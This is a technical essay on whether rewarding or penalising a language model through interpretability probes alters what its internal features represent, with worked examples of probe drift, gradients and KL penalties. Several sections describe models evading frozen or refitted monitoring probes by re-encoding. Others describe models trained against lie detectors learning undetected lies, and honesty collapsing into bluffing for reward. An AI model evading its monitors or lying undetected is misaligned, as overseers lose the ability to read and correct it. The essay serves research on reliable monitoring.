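# Does Tying Reward to an AI Model's Internal Representations Change What They Mean?

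## What it means for an internal representation to mean something

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can read some of what those numbers encode. In some models they have found a direction, a particular weighted sum of the numbers, that is high for toxic text (insults, threats, slurs) and low for harmless text. Suppose a developer finds such a direction and rewards the model for keeping the sum low. After enough training, the sum is low on everything the model writes. The model may have become less toxic, but the training also acted on the sum used to measure toxicity, so a low value is informative only if the direction still means "toxic". To tell whether it does, we need some idea of what it is for a list of numbers to mean something, and a way to test it.

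Developers already use readings of internal representations to train models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained the small open model Gemma-3-1B against a toxicity reading. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used readings of factual accuracy as the reward for training a larger model to hallucinate less.

### Activations, features and probes

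Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". By the last layer, the final token's activation must hold the information the model needs to give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In GPT2-medium, an older model with 24 layers, each activation is a list of 1,024 numbers.

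A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that tracks some property of the input or output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts that property from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by a coefficient, sums the results and adds a constant, giving a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. It flags the text when *s* exceeds a threshold. To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations and fits *w* and *b* to the labels, without changing the model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did this for GPT2-medium with about 560,000 online comments, and its toxicity probe correctly classified 94% of the held-out comments. Another common measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for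 guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Models get their abilities in pre-training, which adjusts their weights until they predict text well. Fine-tuning is further training with a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning, one form of fine-tuning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can use a probe's score as the reward or add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Either method changes the model's weights and therefore its activations, while the probe's *w* and *b* remain fitted to the old model's activations.

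### What could make a feature mean "toxic"

The simplest account, that a feature means whatever activates it, is partly right but too permissive. It implies that a direction that is high for toxic text and low for other text means "toxic", and that a good probe is enough to establish this. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page from an interpretability research group, imagines a probe that reads the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. The information is present, but the model very probably does nothing with it. The same page describes a probe for mentions of France whose training examples nearly all mention Paris too. The probe may have learned to detect Paris, in which case the researcher has mislabeled what it detects.

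So a feature's meaning also depends on its effects. If a high reading on a user's message leads later layers to produce a cautious reply, the feature plays part of the role that the concept "toxic" plays for a person. Its relations to other features matter too. An insult should count as a case of toxicity, and an apology should count against it. Conceptual role semantics is the philosophical view that a representation's content comes from its function within the system.

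*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Harding, turns ideas of this sort into tests. Harding sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, which a probe can show on examples it has not seen. The system must use that information, so that removing it and nothing else makes the output worse in the expected way. And it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. In Harding's toy example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model has encoded "waltzes" as a verb, changing that encoding to "noun" should make it accept the sentence.

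The requirement about error matters a good deal once training is involved. If the toxicity feature no longer responds to politely worded contempt after training, it could now mean "crude insult", or it could still mean "toxic" and be wrong about contempt. Harding's third test can help distinguish these readings. The test is to set the activation for those texts to the toxic value, change nothing else, and see whether the model then handles them better. If it does, the later layers still use the direction to represent toxicity, and the feature's failure to respond was a mistake. If it does not, the narrower reading becomes more plausible.

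Philosophers disagree about how much of this to build into the definition. Harding's claims are always relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes them less general and therefore less explanatory. It also questions whether the capacity for error should be a criterion, since a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success on a narrow task. The dispute matters for fine-tuning because, if "represents toxicity" means "represents toxicity for this task", changing the task puts the claim back in question whether or not the activations change.

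Other views tie a state's content to its history, roughly to what selection or learning established the state for. Harding remarks that these views are awkward to apply to language models, which are pre-trained and then tuned with different objectives. On such a view, a new reward could in principle change what a feature is for, and so what it means, before the activations had changed much. None of the usual measurements would detect that change in meaning.

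Herrmann and Levinstein ask the narrower question of when an internal representation of truth counts as a belief. They want it to be accurate, coherent (a sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Each criterion is a matter of degree and applies to a model at a single time. People's beliefs mostly persist from day to day, but Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require similar stability of a model whose weights are changing, and they leave the question open. There is thus no settled philosophical standard for when a feature has kept its meaning through training, but one can compare the ingredients of that meaning (the cases, the consequences, and the relations to other features) before and after.

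### Four things that can happen to a feature

A toxicity score can fall because the new model writes fewer insults, which is what the developer wanted and involves no change of meaning. To separate that from a change in the encoding, a researcher has to run the same collection of texts through the old and new models. Any difference in how the two models encode those texts is representation drift, which can take four forms that matter here.

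- **Relocation.** The model still encodes the same distinction, but along another direction or at another offset.
- **Change of scope.** The feature comes to respond to a different set of cases, as with the polite contempt above.
- **Change of role.** The feature responds to the same cases, but different outputs or inferences follow. A high reading on a user's message used to make a cautious reply likely, and now it makes the model change the subject.
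- **Loss of the distinction.** Toxic and harmless texts no longer differ in the activations in any way that a probe can find.

Several of these can happen together. Whether a distinction counts as lost also depends on the probe. A linear probe, the weighted sum above, can fail where a small neural network succeeds, because the model may encode the distinction in a form that no single direction captures.

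The distinction is lost only in the last case. Relocation doesn't change the meaning on any of the accounts above, at least if the rest of the network has adjusted to the move. Theorists disagree about changes of scope and role. Someone who thinks a feature means the cases that activate it will say that a change of scope changes its meaning but a change of role doesn't. A conceptual-role theorist will care most about the change of role.

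### A shifted threshold

Relocation is easy to mistake for success or for loss. Suppose toxic texts score +2 on a probe and harmless ones score −2, so an alarm set at 0 goes off for every toxic text and no harmless one. If training then lowers every score by 4, the toxic texts score −2 and the harmless ones −6. The alarm no longer goes off for any text, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

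The alarm never fires again, so a developer who watches only the alarm would think toxicity had vanished. But every toxic text still scores above every harmless one, since −2 is greater than −6, so AUROC is still 1. A new threshold at −4 separates the two groups perfectly. The scores have shifted, but the model still distinguishes toxic text from harmless text. These numbers also don't measure the model's behavior, and it could be writing exactly as many insults as before.

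Applying any strictly increasing function *g* to all the scores, such as subtracting 4, leaves AUROC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical inference from imperfect measures, gives a short proof. AUROC is the probability that *S*₁ > *S*₀, where *S*₁ is the score of a random positive case and *S*₀ that of a random negative one. Since *g*(*S*₁) > *g*(*S*₀) exactly when *S*₁ > *S*₀, the probability stays the same. The paper uses this result to show that no new threshold will repair a ranking that has got worse.

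It matters that the shift is the same for all texts. If training had lowered only the toxic texts' scores by 4, both groups would sit at −2 and the probe's AUROC would drop to 0.5. The alarm would be silent in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart from the alarm alone.

Real models do shift in this way. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe for harmful content stayed fixed while the model was trained. Harmful and benign scores both ended up below the probe's boundary but were still separable. Such shifts also happen without training against the probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes that flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped the underlying model for an updated public version. Across 16 such updates, the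 largest error was in the opposite direction from the toy case, with the share of harmless prompts flagged rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons they ran on those updates.

Where the ranking has survived, resetting the threshold is an easy fix. Shire and Kim did this using stored harmless prompts, with no new labels, and the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) takes the same approach, keeping the probe's coefficients and moving the threshold to the 95th percentile of harmless scores. In the toy case, with a threshold a little above −6, the toxic texts at −2 would set off the alarm again.

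### What each test detects and what it misses

Researchers have four main tools for telling the outcomes apart. A frozen probe is one that they fit once and leave alone while the model trains. A refitted probe is one that they fit again, or update, on the changed model's activations. Boundary cases are texts on which the intended concept and its near neighbours disagree. A causal intervention changes the feature inside the running model and records what happens to the output. In clean cases the results would look like this:

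| What happened | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Boundary cases | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation to a new offset | Alarm wrong, AUROC unchanged | Works | Same sorting once the threshold moves | Same effect |
| Relocation to a new direction | AUROC falls | Works | Same sorting with the new probe | Old direction weak, new one works |
| Change of scope | Works on typical cases | Works on typical cases | Different sorting | Often the same effect |
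| Change of role | Works | Works | Same sorting | Different effect |
| Loss | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | No sorting | Hard to interpret |

The frozen probe is the most direct way to check whether the original probe still works, provided that one looks at its AUROC as well as whether it flags texts. But it cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a lost one. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, with toxic texts at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), and a probe reads the first number. If training moves the groups to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the probe gives every text a score of 0, just as it would if both groups had collapsed onto (0, 0). Wehner and Fritz add a held-out probe, which they fit on separate data before training and never use in training. If the held-out probe keeps working where the training probe fails, the model has probably evaded one particular probe and left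 the feature largely in place.

Refitting resolves the rotated case, since a probe that reads the second number separates the groups perfectly. But a refitted probe can succeed too easily, because it is fitted to labels and will use anything in the activations that predicts them. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a lexical baseline, which uses only the words in a prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.813 at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. As long as a model encodes the words in its prompt, a new probe may do about as well even if nothing resembling a concept of harm is left. Refitting can also hide a change of scope. If the old direction has stopped responding to polite contempt but such examples are still labeled toxic, the new probe will find some other trace of contempt and combine the two. A high score therefore shows that the distinction can be recovered from the activations,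 but not that the model still represents it in one place or uses it at all.

Detecting a change of scope requires boundary cases, because averages hide such changes. Suppose that one in ten toxic texts in a test set is polite contempt, and that after training these texts score the same as harmless ones. The other toxic texts still outrank every harmless text. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Most people would call that a good probe, even though it can't distinguish polite contempt from harmless text. If the test set contains no polite contempt, AUROC is 1.

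Probes for truth had a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein recount how an earlier team's probes told true statements from false ones with high accuracy on data without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth on the original sentences. The model wasn't trained between the two measurements, so the label was flawed from the start. To show that a reward made a feature narrow, researchers therefore have to test the boundary cases on the old model too, and they can only test the cases they think of.

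Only an intervention directly tests what role a representation plays in the model. Lee and colleagues subtracted their toxicity direction from GPT2-medium's last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model's predictions of ordinary text got only slightly worse. This is decent evidence that the direction is involved in producing toxic output. Repeating the experiment after training, with the same subtraction and prompts, would show whether the direction's effects had changed.

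The result of an intervention can be hard to interpret because one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties, so a push meant to change one property may also change another. Researchers call it entanglement when two properties that ought to be independent share part of their encoding. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave other properties approximately as they were, and that the output change in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has disrupted something else. A push that has no effect is also ambiguous. Bau Lab points out that the model may be using the information for some other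 task. The information may also have moved, in which case the experimenter is pushing along a direction that no longer carries it.

The effect of intervening on a feature can also mislead, because training can change the part of the network that produces the feature without changing the part that responds to it. Lee and colleagues found vectors in GPT2-medium's weights that promote toxic words when an activation triggers them. They then fine-tuned the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to prefer the harmless ones. It wrote much less toxic text, but the vectors had hardly changed. Instead, the model's activations now fell outside the regions that trigger the vectors, and when the researchers reactivated the vectors by hand, the toxic output came back. Intervening on that model shows how its later layers would respond to a toxic signal, but not whether the model still produces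 one.

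## How a training signal reaches a representation

Lee and colleagues used a loss that didn't measure activations, but training with it still suppressed the activation of the toxic vectors. A training signal can therefore reach a feature that nobody targeted. When a developer targets a feature with a probe, the effect depends on how the developer connects the probe to the training.

### Four ways to connect a probe to training

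The most direct way is to make the probe's score part of the loss. Wehner and Fritz did this in one of their two methods, in which Gemma-3-1B learned to predict toxic online comments. The loss was

L = L_LM + λ·p(h).

Here L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the comments, h is the model's average activation at layer 20, p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that h is toxic, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. Training computes the gradient of L, the rate at which L changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce L. Since p(h) is a smooth function of h, the gradient passes back through the probe to the weights that produce h. The probe's coefficients stay fixed. We call a penalty applied this way a differentiated penalty.

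A developer can instead use the probe's score as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, did this with a half-billion-parameter model that solves arithmetic puzzles. The model writes a solution, a probe estimates from the model's activations whether the solution is correct, and that estimate is the reward. Training uses only the value of the estimate and does not differentiate through the probe.

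Prasad and colleagues attached the probe to a frozen copy of the original model, separate from the model in training. The model in training writes a correction or retraction of a claim it may have got wrong. The frozen copy processes that text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The reward is this score multiplied by two others, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original model also assigns. This setup is close to the usual reward model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number.

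The remaining option uses the probe only before training starts. In Wehner and Fritz's other method, the original model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The probe labelled the answer with the lowest toxicity score "chosen" and the one with the highest "rejected". The model then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised as a way to learn from preferences without a reward model. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

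−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability, relative to the original model, and the rejected one loses it. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and every pair gets the same weight. Once the model orders a pair correctly, the pull from that pair weakens.

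The label depends only on which answer has the higher probe score, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same label as scores of 0.52 and 0.48.

### Where the gradient goes

Take a penalty p(s) on the probe's score s = w·h. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the activation is

∂p/∂h = p′(s)·w.

Since p′(s) is a single number, the gradient points along w, the probe's own direction. If the penalty rises with s, training pushes h in the direction −w. Training can only change weights, so h may also shift in other directions, but a small enough step on this penalty alone will lower the penalty. The formula doesn't include what the model writes, so the push on h is just as strong if the later layers don't use s.

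The shape of p determines where the push weakens or stops. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the penalty for a single probe is max(0, 1 + s) on each token. It pushes with constant strength until s reaches −1 and then stops. Wehner and Fritz's penalty is a probability, whose slope, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The push is therefore weak on the texts that the probe rates most likely to be toxic.

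With a reward, the quantity to maximise is the average over everything the model might write:

J = Σ π(y)·R(y).

The weights affect π, because they determine which texts are likely. They also affect R if the probe reads the trained model's own activations. The product rule gives Σ R∇π + Σ π∇R, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Since ∇π = π∇log π, this becomes

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R],

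where E is the average over texts that the model writes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive this for the general case, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, restate it for language models. E[R ∇log π] makes texts with high rewards more likely. E[∇R] raises the reward of a given text by changing how the model encodes it.

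Standard policy gradient, the usual reinforcement-learning update for language models, computes E[R ∇log π]. This is the full gradient of expected reward when the reward doesn't depend on the weights, as when a program checks an answer. If the probe reads the trained model's own activations, the full gradient also includes E[∇R], which the standard update omits. This term would raise the reward by changing how the model represents a given text. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, E[∇R] is 0. DPO has no such term either, because its labels are fixed before training begins.

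*Alignment via Training Against Probes* differentiates the penalty. It samples new answers from the model at every step, then backpropagates the penalty through the model's activations on those answers. If R is minus the penalty, this corresponds to the E[∇R] term in the gradient of expected reward, without the E[R ∇log π] term.

| Connection | Whose activations the probe reads | Effect of re-encoding the same text |
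|---|---|---|
| Differentiated penalty | The trained model's | Changes the penalty, and the gradient pushes for it |
| Reward from own activations | The trained model's | Changes the reward, but the update gives no credit for it |
| Reward from a frozen copy | The original model's | None |
| Ranking for DPO | The original model's, before training | None |

When a reward comes from the activations of the model being trained, rather than a frozen copy, the same text can earn a different reward later in training. If all the readings drift by the same amount, this has little effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy gradient method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing. But if the drift lowers the readings of some texts more than others, it changes which texts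 the training favours.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking answers by probe score gives the model an incentive to keep the probed feature, because the model must distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The derivation supports this only to a limited extent. The model receives texts and labels, as it would if a separate text classifier had ranked the answers, so any special effect must come from which texts the probe picks.

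### How a reward for text can change a feature

Scoring replies with a frozen copy removes the direct push on the trained model's activations, but training can still change the model's features because the same weights produce both its features and its behaviour. For example, a model might have two weights, a and v. On a hostile prompt, it computes a feature h = a and then insults the user with probability σ(v·h). If a = 2 and v = 1, the chance of an insult is σ(2), or about 88%. A frozen copy scores the reply −1 for an insult and 0 for a polite answer.

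The average reward is −σ(v·a). The slope of σ at 2 is 0.105, so the gradient is −0.105 × v = −0.105 for a and −0.105 × a = −0.21 for v. One step of size 1 lowers a, the feature's reading on this prompt, from 2 to 1.895 and lowers v to 0.79. The chance of an insult drops to about 82%. The reading falls even though the reward was not computed from the trained model's activations. The larger change is in v, which sets the feature's role, meaning how strongly it affects the reply.

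Now suppose v = 0, so the model computes the feature but doesn't use it. A differentiated penalty would still lower a, without making insults any rarer. The frozen copy's reward would leave a unchanged in the first step, because a has no effect on the reply, but it would make v negative. The model would then be using the feature, and a high reading would make insults less likely. Something like this may have happened to Yeung and Ramaswamy's model. Pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect on its accuracy before probe-based training and a small positive effect afterwards.

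Real networks have far more sharing than this. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out to first order how an update on one training item affects another. The effect is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, found by multiplying their slopes weight by weight and adding the results. The same expansion applies to a probe's reading *s*. Making text i more likely changes the reading on text j in proportion to ∇log π(yᵢ)·∇sⱼ. The reading stays the same only if these gradients are at right angles.

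Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggest that such side effects can be large. Their models judged whether short programs were correct. The verdict "buggy" received a reward of r if the model also supplied an input on which the program demonstrably failed, and the verdict "correct" received b without any check. Before training, a share p of the models' proposed inputs were valid, so an honest attempt on a buggy program received an average reward of p·r. When p·r was three times b, the rewards for buggy programs also affected verdicts on correct ones. Two models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, even though "buggy" could never receive a reward on those programs. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from gradients measured before training that this would happen once p·r reached about 2.2 times b.

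Selection among texts can also lead training away from what the developer wanted. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a blunt insult 60% of the time, a veiled insult 30% of the time and an apology 10% of the time. A frozen probe gives these toxicity scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 minus the score, they earn 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the average is 0.39. If each answer has its own adjustable log-probability, an average policy-gradient step changes it by the answer's probability times its reward above the average:

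- blunt insult: 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.39) = −0.174
- veiled insult: 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.39) = +0.123
- apology: 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.39) = +0.051

After one step of size 1 and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the shares are about 53%, 36% and 11%. The veiled insult gains about six percentage points and the apology about one, even though the apology receives a higher reward. The model was already writing veiled insults more often, so the update had more of them to reinforce. The update also strengthens whatever features the model uses to write them.

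### The easiest-route hypothesis

A model could often improve its score either by behaving differently or by encoding the same behaviour differently. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that gradient descent "generally takes the path of least resistance". A probe has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well at the task, but if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer intends, the probe only has to be harder to break than that behaviour is to learn, which is a much lower bar.

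In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, turns a similar idea into a design rule: don't fight gradient descent. The essay's example is a model trained on mathematics written in pirate speak. A developer who wants the model to learn only the mathematics could delete the "pirate" direction from every gradient. But predicting pirate speak still lowers the training loss, so training eventually finds another way to produce it. Goodfire expects a naive differentiated penalty to fail for the same reason, and offers the frozen copy as one way to avoid the problem.

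The hypothesis makes different predictions for different connections. With a differentiated penalty on one frozen direction, the model should evade the probe by re-encoding, which should be easy because an activation has a thousand or more other directions available and later layers can adjust. With a frozen copy, re-encoding does not increase the reward, so the model can evade the probe only by producing texts that mislead it. Where such texts are rare or unnatural, changing the behaviour should be easier than evading the probe. Prasad and colleagues explain their result this way, and add that further optimisation could plausibly change it.

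The hypothesis also predicts that making the desired behaviour harder, with the probe and the connection unchanged, should reverse the outcome. Bottman and Oblomkov's study is a useful analogue, though its reward includes no probe and both routes to reward are kinds of behaviour. Given a buggy program, the model can bluff for a guaranteed reward of b or make an honest attempt that earns p·r on average. Across seven conditions, no run with p·r above b ended with honesty collapsed. When p·r was below b, honesty collapsed unless the models got better at honest attempts quickly enough.

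The result depended on whether the model could increase its reward by improving, as well as on the initial expected reward. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for improvement. On a logic task with p·r at 0.95 of b, all four runs with the checker lost honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

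The starting point mattered too. On a harder version of the logic task, a model first trained with a generous payoff for honesty stayed at least 67% honest in three runs after the payoff was cut. The same model trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. So "easiest" has to mean easiest from the current weights, because gradient descent follows the local slope and can take a route that is worse in the long run.

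The hypothesis risks being circular, because one can always say afterwards that whatever training did was the easiest thing. A fair test needs to measure ease before the main experiment. A researcher could train one copy of a model to change only its behaviour, train another to change only the probe's reading while its outputs stay the same, and count the steps each takes. A third copy would then train with the probe. If it regularly evaded the probe in cases where behaviour had been quicker to change, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would also fail if the type of connection determined the outcome regardless of how hard the behaviour was to change.

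People also disagree about which connection generally damages probes more. Nanda is less concerned about rewards that send no gradient through the probe, though he thinks they could still break it. A commenter on his post guesses that reinforcement learning is worse, because a gradient through one probe will mostly break that probe, while evasion learned from rewards may carry over to others. The commenter's worry has some merit, because without a gradient along w, the model has to evade the probe through the text, and text that misleads one probe could well mislead another.

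### The price of departing from the original model

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over texts that the trained model writes. It is 0 when both models give every text the same probability. The developer then maximises E[R] − β·KL, so a higher β makes departures more expensive. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best possible policy is

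π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

DPO builds on this formula, and its β plays the same part.

In the example with the three replies, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives about 0.1% blunt insults, 52% veiled insults and 47% apologies, so even unlimited training would leave the veiled insult ahead. The apology's extra reward of 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the veiled insult by exp(1), or about 2.7, but the original model wrote veiled insults three times as often as apologies. If it had written apologies 30% of the time and veiled insults 10%, the same rewards would give about 89% apologies. A KL penalty thus favours whatever the original model already tended to do, which helps if that model behaves well.

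In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector only to help label pairs of answers. The reference model for their KL penalty was derived from a chat model already trained in honesty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO with a weak KL penalty produced mostly undetected lies, while a strong penalty kept the model honest. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference.

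The penalty also keeps the model's texts close to those on which the reward is accurate, which is one reason Rafailov and colleagues give for using it. This matters as much for a probe as for a reward model, because researchers fit the probe to a limited range of texts. When Cundy and Gleave made β very small, their model's answers became a fixed template with a few phrases swapped in.

KL divergence compares output probabilities, not activations. Suppose a network rotates its toxicity feature and adjusts its later layers to match. Its output probabilities stay the same, so the KL penalty is 0. This is harmless when a frozen copy supplies the reward, because the rotation doesn't change the reward. But if training differentiates a penalty through the network's own activations, the rotation can remove that penalty without increasing the KL penalty, while a real change in behaviour would increase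 it. In that case, the KL penalty can make training more likely to favour evasion.

It therefore matters which requests the developer applies the KL term to. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* computes it on benign requests, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for answering harmful requests differently. Training against frozen probes still left much of the harmful behaviour in place, which suggests that re-encoding was easier than changing the behaviour, even without that penalty.

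The KL term also depends on the weights, but when the penalty is part of the reward, policy gradient can safely drop E[∇R] if the texts come from the current model. The missing term is proportional to the average of ∇log π, which is 0 because probabilities always sum to 1. That identity does not apply to a probe's reading. Zhang and colleagues show that when the texts come from a slightly older version of the model, GRPO's usual KL term lacks a correction factor, so the update does not quite follow the intended objective.

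### Refitting the probe

If the probe is refitted during training, the model can't avoid the penalty for long by shifting or rotating its representation, because the refitted probe detects the new encoding. The model can then avoid the penalty only by using an encoding that this kind of probe can't detect or by producing different text.

The model can avoid the penalty without erasing its internal distinction between harmful and benign answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* refits its harmfulness probes on a fixed set of 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, which the current model re-encodes, but it applies the penalty to new answers that the model writes. If those new answers come to resemble the benign set, the penalty disappears, and the stored harmful answers can remain as distinguishable as before.

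Nanda still finds regular refitting more worrying than a frozen probe. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, a new one fitted after training will probably still work. Refitting during training pushes the model towards being unreadable by any probe, and he expects that enough of this pressure would eventually make it so, though he also thinks refitting probably makes the method more effective. A commenter replied that if a model has so far re-encoded a concept only in ways a linear probe can follow, there is no obvious reason to expect its next change to be different. *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, which came out after this exchange, found that new linear probes could still read the concepts after training with refitted ones. If the easiest-route hypothesis is right, longer training or a behaviour that is harder to give up could reverse that result.

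## How much representations change under ordinary fine-tuning

Suppose a developer adds a probe penalty to a model's training and then finds that the toxicity direction has turned by 30 degrees. This is evidence about the penalty only if the same training without it would have turned the direction less. Features share weights, so they move even when no loss or reward is computed from them. The proper control is a second copy of the model trained with the same data, learning rate and number of steps but no probe. Without such a copy, studies of ordinary fine-tuning give a rough idea of how much movement to expect, which can be a lot.

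### Training on mathematics and code

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to reproduce given solutions token by token. They trained others by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program bases the reward on whether the answer is correct or how many tests the code passes.

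The researchers tracked seven concepts that had nothing to do with either task: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept they ran contrasting texts through the model, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and averaged the activations of each kind. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, their measure is

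ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

A ratio below 1 means training moved the two groups closer together. Supervised fine-tuning did this for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while stereotyping and coordination stayed fairly stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances. Behaviour also changed more under supervised fine-tuning. Across 60 combinations of model and test, scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 under reinforcement learning.

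For each concept, changes in distance also correlated with changes in behaviour. The correlations were 0.57 for coordination, 0.65 for corrigibility, 0.69 for stereotyping, 0.81 for both refusal and self-awareness, −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking. All seven remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the negative signs arise because a direction may encode the absence of a behaviour, or because the behavioural score runs in the opposite direction. That is plausible, but it means the theory didn't predict the signs. The data points are also checkpoints with different kinds and amounts of training, so heavier training could have changed both distance and behaviour without one causing the other.

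Of the four outcomes, this is a partial weakening of the distinction, well short of loss. For one of the models trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a weak KL penalty and 0.92 with a stronger one. A ratio of 0.87 can have little effect on how well a probe separates two groups. If the groups' probe scores follow bell curves four standard deviations apart, AUROC is 0.998. If the distance shrinks to 87% of that and the spread stays the same, AUROC is still 0.993.

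The ratio also doesn't measure direction. If the line between the two averages turned by 90 degrees and kept its length, the ratio would still be 1. The result for reinforcement learning is therefore evidence against compression, but the feature could still have relocated, and the ratio doesn't measure scope or role.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning ran for 351 steps and reinforcement learning for 150. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high, and reinforcement learning included a small KL penalty. Each condition had a single run. In two of the models, adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning cut the average behavioural shift from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting, so reinforcement learning's advantage may come partly from staying closer to the original model. It may also matter that reinforcement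 learning trains the model on text it already tends to write, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source.

In some supervised runs, a behaviour such as sycophancy got worse early and then partly recovered, but the activations kept moving further from the original model's throughout. The behaviour therefore partly recovered without the model restoring its old encoding.

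### Old probes on new models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how far further training rotates a model's safety direction, which a distance ratio does not capture. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The study covers four base models (models with only pre-training) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two successors of each. One is the developer's chat model, and the other is a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its much larger reasoning model R1. Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and chat training rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°.

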